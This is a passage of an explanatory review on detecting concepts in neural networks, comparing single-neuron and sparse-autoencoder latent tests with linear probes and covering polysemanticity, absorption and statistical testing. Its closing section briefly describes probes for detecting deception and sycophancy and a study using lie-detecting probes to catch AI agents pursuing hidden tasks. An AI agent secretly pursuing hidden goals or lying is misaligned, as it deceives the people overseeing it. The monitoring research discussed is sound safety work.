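# Detecting concepts spread across many neurons: joint tests compared with single-neuron and single-direction probes

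## Neurons, directions and the ways a concept can be spread out

A neural network converts an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what those numbers represent. One of its standard tasks is detection, which compares examples with and without a given concept to find whether, and where, the network's internal numbers differ between the two groups. The concept might be "this word names an animal" or "this statement is false". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a concept as a unit of information that stays recognisably the same across contexts. They allow for concepts that no human word fits, which detection from labelled examples cannot find.

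How hard a concept is to detect depends on how the network stores it. Checking neurons one at a time will find a concept that one neuron's activation tracks closely, but it may miss a concept that shifts each of a thousand activations very slightly.

### Activations, neurons and directions

For each input, a layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word for a single output dimension of any component. By this definition, a layer of BERT base, a language model Google released in 2018, has 768 neurons, and each of its attention heads (the parts that move information between words) has 64.

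Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "neuron" more strictly in *Toy Models of Superposition*, only for positions that the architecture itself sets apart, usually by applying a nonlinear function to each number separately. Nothing sets positions apart in this way in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same network in different coordinates. So there is some reason to look for concepts in single coordinates inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks, but rather little in the residual stream.

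A probe can read a direction instead of a single neuron. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed weight and adds the products to get a single measurement. For three neurons with activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃, the measurement is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃. In the following invented example, the concept is "names an animal" and the weights are (1, 1, −1).

| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Reading along the direction |
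|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| horse | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| table | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| chair | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No cutoff on any one neuron separates the animals from the furniture, because neurons 1 and 3 each output 2 for both "horse" and "table", and neuron 2 outputs 1 for both "dog" and "table". The direction separates them perfectly. A single neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others, so searching over directions instead of neurons adds candidates and, in principle, excludes none.

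In practice, someone has to find the weights. A probe is a simple classifier that learns them from labelled examples, and six examples are far too few. Six points in three dimensions can be given two labels in 64 ways, and if no four points lie in the same plane, a direction with a cutoff can reproduce 52 of them. Perfect separation in the table would therefore mean little until the same weights worked on new words.

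The best-known evidence that directions are worth looking for comes from word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. Elhage and colleagues cite the finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", though they note that the result has critics. Barez and colleagues think the weak claim, that some concepts lie along directions, is well supported by probes and by experiments in which adding a direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour. They see substantial evidence against the strong claim that all concepts lie along directions.

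### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated things. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) mentions a neuron that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that may fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are common in large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in a random sample of 50 neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model of 2024, the typical neuron was active in multiple unrelated contexts.

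The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to pass five input features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

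In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. The network can still work if two features rarely occur together and a nonlinear function removes small readings. The number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so there is more room for features in high dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions as a chain of inequalities, in which the number of features active at once is far smaller than the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the total number of features.

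Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and they cite work in which such neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. The cause matters less for detection than the effect, which is that a high activation on a polysemantic neuron does not show which of its several concepts is present.

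### From activations to latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover cleaner units. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as

â = W_dec·f + b_dec.

Training penalises both the gap between a and â and the total activity in f. Each entry of f, called a latent, measures the activations along one direction. If the measurement passes a threshold, the latent adds a multiple of its own decoder direction to the reconstruction. Otherwise it stays at zero. There are many more latents than neurons, but only a few latents are active at a time. In one SAE that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 model, an average of about 59 latents out of some 16,000 are active per token (a word or piece of a word).

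Ideally, SAEs would have what *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls a one-to-one correspondence, with one concept per latent and one latent per concept. Testing units one at a time works best when both conditions hold. Real SAEs fall short of this, and their latents also depend on the training run. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for only 26% to 59% of latents between SAEs trained on different data.

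### What "distributed" can mean

Researchers call a concept distributed in at least three situations that call for different tests.

The concept may lie along one direction that has weight on many neurons, as in the table above. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers evidence that this is common. It took a random subset of latents from an SAE with about a million of them and computed the correlation between each latent and every neuron in all the preceding layers. Manual inspection of the best-matching neurons found almost no resemblance in meaning to the latents. This rules out the possibility that a single neuron represents each of those latents, but it doesn't show whether the weight falls on five neurons or five thousand. A concept is diffuse, at the far end of that range, when many units carry it and each separates it only weakly.

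A concept may also need several directions at once. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, then along the axis that points at Monday, Monday is at 1.00, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, and Thursday and Friday are both at −0.90. A second axis separates the days in each pair. Detecting Monday therefore takes only one axis and a cutoff, while locating all seven days takes two axes.

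Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for independent parts, and dog breeds for parts that never occur together. By this criterion, the weekday circle is much closer to irreducible than typical clusters of latents are. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also indicated that the models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

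*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the weekdays in a circle, but found the stretches between days essentially empty. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activations halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. On this evidence, the model represents the weekday as one of seven states in a plane and stores the time of day almost entirely elsewhere. The weekday still needs two directions, but a smooth curve through the seven points would suggest in-between values that the model does not appear to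 use.

Finally, different units may carry the concept on different inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied SAE latents that track a word's first letter. Latent 6510 of the 16,000-latent SAE mentioned above looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the word "short", but latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", does. Latent 1085's alignment with the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched latent 1085 off, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" dropped sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component.

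They call this absorption and trace it to the penalty on activity. Every input that contains "short" also starts with S, so a dedicated "short" latent that includes the S direction lets the SAE reconstruct the activations with one active latent instead of two. The same can happen with meanings. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a latent for India leaves the latent for Asia to cover everything in Asia except India. The gaps can be small and hard to predict. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a latent that might fire on 95% of the tokens beginning with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

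Splitting is a milder version in which each part is easy to recognise. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that one "San Francisco" latent became two and then eleven as the SAE grew from 1 million to 4 million to 34 million latents.

A concept can be distributed in one of these ways and compact in another. For example, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations still classifies "short" correctly, so "starts with S" is close to a single direction in the model and is distributed only in the SAE's dictionary. Researchers who report that a concept is distributed should specify which units it is distributed across.

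### Four numbers for judging a unit

Effect size is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a neuron averages 1.2 on examples with the concept and 1.0 on examples without it, and the standard deviation in each group is 0.5, the effect size is 0.4. Collecting more examples makes the estimate more precise but does not make the effect larger.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the neuron were unrelated to the concept. It is not the probability that the neuron is unrelated to the concept. With 50 examples in each group, an observed effect size of 0.4 gives a p-value just under 0.05, the conventional cutoff.

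Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. For a true effect size of 0.4 and a p-value cutoff of 0.05, power is about 50% with 50 examples per group and about 80% with 100. At 50% power, a test misses a real effect half the time, so a null result is weak evidence that there is no effect.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If both groups follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.61. In the table of six words, neuron 1 has an AUROC of 0.72 and the direction has an AUROC of 1.

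### One unit, one direction, or the whole set

A single-unit test scores each neuron or latent separately and corrects for the number tested. A fitted direction gives every unit a weight learned from labelled examples, and must be tested on examples not used in the fitting. A joint test gives a single result for whether a set of units, taken together, carries any information about the concept.

Detection methods differ in what information they discard. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons carries the concept with an effect size of 0.1, and there are 100 examples per group. Testing every neuron at the 0.05 cutoff would produce about 50 false alarms if none carried the concept, so a standard correction divides the cutoff by 1,000. With that stricter cutoff, the tests detect fewer than one of the 1,000 neurons on average. But if all the effects point the same way and the noise in the neurons is independent,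 the plain sum of their activations has an effect size of about 3.2, which is easy to detect with 100 examples per group.

If the whole concept is instead in one neuron, with an effect size of 1, and the other 999 contain only noise, the single-unit test finds that neuron almost every time. In the plain sum, noise from the other neurons reduces the effect size to about 0.03. Even when pooling detects a concept, the result alone does not show which neurons are responsible.

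A fitted direction can suit either case, since its weight can be on one neuron or spread across all of them. But fitting it means estimating 1,000 weights from 200 examples, and that many weights could fit almost any labelling of those examples, including a random one.

It would be better to pool exactly the neurons that encode a concept together. Sajjad and colleagues call these group neurons, and call neurons that carry a concept alone focused neurons. Reing and colleagues compare a group to the eight bits that encode a letter in ASCII. One bit determines whether the letter is upper or lower case, but whether it is a vowel depends on several bits together. When the code is unknown, any subset of neurons could be the relevant group, and the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT base have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, a number with 232 digits.

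## The case for testing one neuron or feature at a time

Testing units one at a time avoids a search over groups of units. In a layer with 768 neurons, there are only 768 candidates to test, rather than 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. A researcher can score every unit against the labels in one pass over the labelled examples, then rank the units, correct for the number tested, and inspect those with the highest scores.

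### Scoring and ranking

The simplest score is the difference between a unit's average activation on examples with the concept and its average on examples without it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used this score in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* to rank the neurons of multilingual BERT by how strongly they responded to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. The rankings were fairly consistent across languages. For grammatical number, 70 of the top 100 neurons in Spanish were also in the top 100 in French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

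Ranking neurons by the raw difference in their average activations ignores noise. A neuron whose averages differ by 2 with a standard deviation of 10 ranks above one whose averages differ by 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, even though the first has an effect size of 0.2 and the second has an effect size of 1. Effect size and AUROC avoid this problem because neither depends on the scale of the activations.

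Average precision is another common score. Precision at a given cutoff is the share of examples scoring above it that have the concept, and average precision is the mean of these values over the cutoffs where one more positive example is included. Its chance level is the share of positive examples in the data, which is about 0.29 for 400 positive and 1,000 negative examples. An average precision of 0.5 on that data is well above chance, while an AUROC of 0.5 is at chance.

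All these scores can miss a concept that doesn't consistently shift activations in one direction. Suppose a neuron outputs about 0 when the concept is present, and either −3 or 3, equally often, when it is absent. The neuron separates the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its difference in means is zero. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing an activation reduces uncertainty about the label, would detect this relationship.

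### Correcting for the number of units

Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value cutoff by the number of tests, lowers a cutoff of 0.05 to about 0.000003 for 16,000 SAE latents. It keeps the probability of at least one false alarm at 5% or less, no matter how the latents are correlated.

With a correction for multiple tests, the number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of latents. Detecting an effect size of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 100 examples per group for a single test, about 380 with the correction for 16,000 latents, and about 570 with the correction for 16 million. Weak effects are the main difficulty, since an effect size of 0.1 needs about 6,000 examples per group with 16,000 latents.

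False discovery rate control is more lenient than Bonferroni because it allows some false alarms, as long as they are, on average, a small share of the latents reported. The standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/16,000, and reports the first k latents. The cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's if the procedure reports one latent, and 100 times higher if it reports 100.

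For example, suppose 200 of the 16,000 latents carry the concept with an effect size of 0.5, and each group has 100 examples. If activations are normally distributed and the latents are independent, we would expect roughly these results.

| Rule | p-value cutoff | Real latents found, out of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 188 | 790 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 0.0003 | 94 | 5 |
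| Bonferroni | 0.000003 | 26 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni correction suits a researcher who wants a single latent to rely on, while false discovery rate control suits one who wants a list of latents to investigate. The guarantee of false discovery rate control can fail when latents are correlated in certain ways. This is one reason to use knockoffs, which are synthetic variables that imitate the correlations among the real latents.

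Neither correction makes the best latent's score trustworthy. If all 16,000 latents were noise, the best of them would have an observed effect size of about 0.56 with 100 examples per group, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.65. The best latent therefore needs a new score on fresh examples and, ideally, a comparison with the best latent from a randomly generated dictionary.

### What a named unit makes possible

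Testing one neuron or feature at a time identifies a specific component to study. A researcher can read the texts that activate it most, predict which new texts will activate it, and switch it off to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This approach also has little room to overfit, because the labels only determine which unit scores highest, and the correction for multiple testing already accounts for that choice.

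Testing single neurons is useful only if individual neurons have recognisable functions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best recent evidence of this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They scored neurons by how much each contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed every other neuron at its average activation.

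The faithfulness of a circuit is the share of the preference that survives:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none).

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, and m_none is the gap when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the gap is 4 in the full model, m_none is 0, and the gap is 3.8 with only the neurons outside the circuit fixed at their averages, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula with only the circuit's neurons fixed at their averages, and should be close to 0. On 40 held-out pairs per template, about 200 of these neurons, out of about 459,000 in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

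Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller than those built from neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. First, researchers had measured the output of each feed-forward block instead of the activations inside it, where the architecture sets individual neurons apart. Using the inner activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they had estimated each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients, which average the model's sensitivity over several intermediate activations and can be noisy. Switching to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around each input, closed the rest of the gap.

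They also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method returned 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

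This is good evidence that some behaviours depend on few neurons, but it supports single-unit detection only indirectly. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the output, so a neuron in the circuit might have a poor AUROC for "plural subject" and a search based on labels could miss it. Two hundred neurons are also a lot to examine, and the 23 in the Texas example were the ones that made the most sense. Even so, adjusting one of the six groups, "state", did not change the top answer.

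### Expert neurons and single-concept neurons

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) scored neurons against labels. For each concept, such as "cat", they had a language model write sentences that mentioned it, and drew negative examples from sentences about other concepts. They treated every neuron as a classifier and called it an expert if its average precision exceeded a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. In a pilot with GPT-2, repeating the search with different sentences gave sets of experts that overlapped by about 80%. They settled on 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences per concept, so an unrelated neuron would be very unlikely to reach even the lowest threshold.

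Related concepts tended to share expert neurons. Across 1,000 word pairs, the overlap between two concepts' experts in Pythia 12B, an open research model, had a correlation of 0.79 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.84 for agreement between people. Of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with 0.6% and 8% in two baselines.

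The comparison with embeddings is less convincing. The similarity between the model's final-layer vectors for single words had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the human ratings, but each set of expert neurons was based on 400 sentences, so the difference may come more from the extra context than from the use of neurons. The match with human ratings was also best at the lowest threshold, which suggests that the useful information was spread across many moderately good neurons rather than concentrated in one excellent neuron per concept.

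A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) describes a search for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The search used four prediction tasks from emergency departments and treated diagnostic codes as concepts. There were 2,304 neurons to test, 192 in each of 12 layers.

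The first step was to compute the mutual information between each neuron and each concept. A neuron's saliency for a concept is −log(p), where p is the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information. Its selectivity is its saliency for that concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts, so a perfect grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1.

For each task, Knauer and Rodner reported the neuron-concept pair with the best balance of the two measures. Two of the four pairs were significant after Bonferroni correction. One paired a neuron in layer 12 with congenital malformations (selectivity 0.73) in the task of predicting transfer to intensive care. The other paired a neuron in layer 8 with transport accidents (selectivity 0.62) in the task of predicting hospitalisation. No neuron had a selectivity above 0.73, and they concluded that they had not found a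 grandmother cell.

In their test, saliency can never be significant, so the outcome depends on selectivity alone. The smallest possible p-value for saliency is 1/2,304, and the correction multiplies it by twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts, which always gives a result above 1. They acknowledge this, and also that the test assumes independent scores, which is doubtful for neurons in connected layers and diagnoses in a hierarchy. Saliency also compares neurons only with one another, so if all 2,304 neurons carried a concept equally well, none would stand out.

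### Good classifiers on poor rankings

A common way to check a ranking is to give a classifier only the top-ranked neurons and measure its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this accuracy can depend more on the classifier than on the ranking. They compared a ranking by difference in means with two rankings from classifiers. One used the weights of a linear classifier. The other added neurons one by one according to how much they helped a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that activations follow bell curves. They also included a random ranking and deliberately bad rankings made by reversing each of the three.

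They then paired each of the seven rankings with each of the two classifiers, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In almost half of these combinations, every unreversed ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed one. In the rest, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian classifier sometimes won this way because it was better at memorising the labels of particular words. Elsewhere it lost because the activations did not follow bell curves. Accurate predictions from 50 neurons therefore do not show that those neurons are the best 50. Keeping the classifier fixed and comparing the ranking with a random one is a better test.

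Difference in means usually gave less accurate classifiers than the other two rankings, but it was better at finding neurons that the model used. To test whether the model used the top-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov shifted them towards their average for a different value of the attribute and checked whether the model produced the same word in a different form. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed the word's form in 37% of predictions.

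Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never worked and caused errors in only 1% of predictions. In most combinations, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could be set to zero without affecting the output. This weakens one of the main reasons for testing single units, because if switching off a neuron changes nothing, the neuron may be irrelevant or other neurons may carry the same information.

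### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A more basic objection is that most neurons are polysemantic, and the labelled examples reveal a neuron's other concepts only if those concepts appear in the examples.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, accept that neurons are polysemantic but argue that different concepts occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation. They took the top 30% of GPT-2's neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones, and found that the two groups overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. However, they ranked neurons by activation strength within each class, so a neuron with large activations on all text would count as a top neuron for both.

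One method assigns each neuron a range of activations for each concept, from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on examples of the concept. To remove the concept, the method sets the neuron to zero only when its activation falls in that range.

They tested this on models that sorted news stories into four topics. In GPT-2, setting half the neurons in the second-to-last layer to zero on every input cut accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target topic and 16 on the others. Setting them to zero only within the range cut accuracy by 85 and 6 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, where they used 30% of the neurons, accuracy on the target topic fell by about 93 points either way, but the range method reduced the loss on the other topics from 66 points to 48. It also did much less damage to Llama's predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity on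 Wikipedia, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the range method and to 12.8 when the neurons were always zero.

Ranges help, but a loss of 48 points on the other topics shows that they don't separate concepts cleanly. This may be because the ranges are wide. If two concepts have bell-shaped activations with the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains 93% of the activations for the other. When the means are three standard deviations apart, it contains 31%, and at five it contains less than 1%. Ranges can therefore separate concepts on a neuron that already distinguishes them sharply, but they do almost nothing for a diffuse concept.

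### Latents that split or absorb a concept

SAEs are meant to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, but testing latents one at a time runs into splitting and absorption.

Splitting a concept across several latents makes each latent's score worse. Suppose eleven latents each fire on a different eleventh of the examples of a concept and on nothing else. Together they detect it perfectly, but each has an AUROC of only about 0.55. With 100 examples per group, a typical latent would fire on nine positive examples and no negative ones. Its p-value would be about 0.003, roughly a thousand times the Bonferroni cutoff for 16,000 latents, so a single-unit search would probably find none of them.

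Mild splits are easier to handle. Chanin and colleagues detected them with k-sparse probing, which trains classifiers on the best one, two, three or more latents. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The first two latents, one for upper case and one for lower case, would both rank near the top of a single-unit search.

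Absorption is worse because the best-scoring latent appears to match the concept. Latent 6510, for example, appears to detect "starts with S" but misses "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can lower an SAE's training loss. A simplified version of the proof assumes that each concept has strength 1 and its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

| Token | "S" and "short" latents without absorption | "S" and "short" latents with absorption |
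|---|---|---|
| sample | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| short | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, because the absorbing "short" latent adds both directions, but the total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average activity of the two latents is

P(S and "short") × (2 − δ) + P(S without "short").

The SAE's training penalises activity, so it favours δ = 1. In an experiment on artificial data, Chanin and colleagues included the general concept in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. By the formula, absorption reduces average activity from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE learned absorption. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned a separate latent for each. When the strength of the general concept varied, absorption was partial. In one case, the general concept's latent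 output 1.00 when that concept occurred alone and 0.22 when both occurred.

Absorption barely lowers a single-unit score. A latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S and on nothing else has an AUROC of 0.975, enough to rank first in almost any comparison. If the missing 5% are always the same few words, collecting more examples won't help, and someone using the latent to monitor text would miss those words every time. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't fire at all and one other latent clearly takes over.

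One response to absorption is to go back to neurons. Arora and colleagues cite absorption and reconstruction errors as reasons to test how well neurons work before training an SAE. Using neurons removes absorption but brings back polysemanticity. Another response is that absorption matters less for detection than for monitoring, since latent 6510 still correctly indicates that the model represents "starts with S". But finding the cases it misses requires comparing it with a more complete detector. Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe on the raw activations, and the probe had a higher F1 score on the first-letter task than the best latents of any SAE they tested.

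## The case for fitting one direction across all neurons

The linear probe that beat the best SAE latents in the first-letter experiment uses all of a layer's activations at once. The main argument for probes is that they can add up evidence too weak to notice in any one neuron. Their main limitation is that they add it up into a single number, and some concepts cannot be detected from any such sum.

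### Learning the weights from examples

In the earlier example of 1,000 independent neurons with effect sizes of 0.1, the plain sum had an effect size of 3.2, but a researcher would not know in advance that equal weights are best. The simplest way to learn the weights is to set each one to the neuron's difference in average activation between the two groups. Each learned weight then includes some sampling error. If D is the effect size with ideal weights, p is the number of neurons, n is the number of training examples per group and every neuron has a standard deviation of 1, the effect size on new examples is about

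D² / √(D² + 2p/n).

With 50 training examples per group, this gives 10/√50, or 1.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84. With 1,000 per group, the AUROC is 0.98. The best single neuron has an AUROC of 0.53 however many examples there are.

The formula also shows that this approach does badly when the whole concept is in one neuron. If that neuron has an effect size of 1, the direction learned from 50 examples per group has an effect size of only 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.54, because errors in the other 999 weights add noise that hides most of the neuron's signal.

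### Three ways to choose a direction

The method above is called difference of means. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the lists of average activations with and without the concept, its weights are

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

The Fisher direction, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, also takes account of noise:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies within the groups and how the neurons vary together. With the true Σ, no other direction has a larger effect size. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that this direction reduces to the difference of means when the neurons are uncorrelated and equally noisy.

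Logistic regression finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

where xᵢ is the list of activations for example i, and yᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The sum is large when examples fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. The last term penalises large weights, which would otherwise grow without limit whenever a direction separates the training examples perfectly.

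An example with two correlated neurons shows how the three methods differ. Suppose that within each group, both neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. The concept raises the average of neuron 1 by 1 and has no effect on neuron 2.

| Method | Weights, scaled so the first is 1 | Effect size | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
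| Logistic regression, moderate penalty | (1, −0.4) | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Fisher direction | (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 0.88 |

Difference of means gives neuron 2 no weight, because that neuron carries no information about the concept by itself. But the two neurons tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the Fisher direction gives neuron 2 a large weight to cancel the shared noise. Subtracting 0.8 times neuron 2 from neuron 1 leaves the signal at 1 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6.

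Logistic regression falls between the Fisher direction and difference of means. For a large sample of bell-shaped data like this, its direction is (Σ + cI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix and c grows with the penalty. Without a penalty, c is 0 and this is the Fisher direction. With a very strong penalty, it approaches difference of means. The table uses c = 1.

The Fisher direction's advantage depends on a good estimate of Σ. For 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer examples than activations, the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the estimate.

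The three methods can disagree much more in a real model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. They then tried to predict which instruction the model would follow from its activations. At its best layer, the Fisher direction reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.81 for difference of means. The absolute cosine between the Fisher and difference-of-means directions (0 if perpendicular, 1 if parallel) averaged 0.022, not much more than the 0.012 expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

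The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing the model's behaviour. In the two-neuron example, the concept moves activations along (1, 0), which only difference of means recovers. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) recommends difference of means on similar grounds. It reports that the method classified true and false statements about as well as logistic regression and found directions that influenced the model's outputs more. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on a single model. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, and difference of means was better at inducing them. For sycophancy, the pattern was reversed. They attribute the reversal partly to the data, so neither method is a safe default for both purposes.

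### Turning a probe into a test

When there are more neurons than training examples, a direction can fit even random labels, so a probe's score on those examples is not evidence that the neurons encode the concept.

A valid test has four steps:

1. Split the examples into a training set and a held-out set, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Fit the direction on the training set, including any choice of layer or penalty.
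3. Compute the AUROC on the held-out set.
4. Shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure many times, and count how often the AUROC is at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + the number of shuffles), so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001.

In the example with 1,000 weak neurons and 100 examples per group, we could train on half the examples and score the other half. The held-out AUROC would be about 0.84, and only about one shuffle in 20 would score above 0.60, so the test would almost certainly detect the concept. If the concept were in one neuron instead, the expected AUROC would be 0.54, well within the range of the shuffles, and the test would miss the concept about four times in five.

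Shuffling only rules out chance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got balanced accuracies between 0.494 and 0.498 from three shuffles, far below any of their probes. Three shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.25, but with 5,000 examples the gap is much too large to be luck. Their other baseline, a classifier that used only which instructions conflicted, how they were worded and who gave which one, reached 0.80 without any activations. The Fisher direction clearly improved on this. Difference of means barely did, at 0.81, though it would have passed a test based on shuffling alone.

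### Probes for sabotage and unspoken lies

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for probes. They trained probes to detect when a language model says something it believes to be false, then used them to catch AI agents pursuing hidden tasks.

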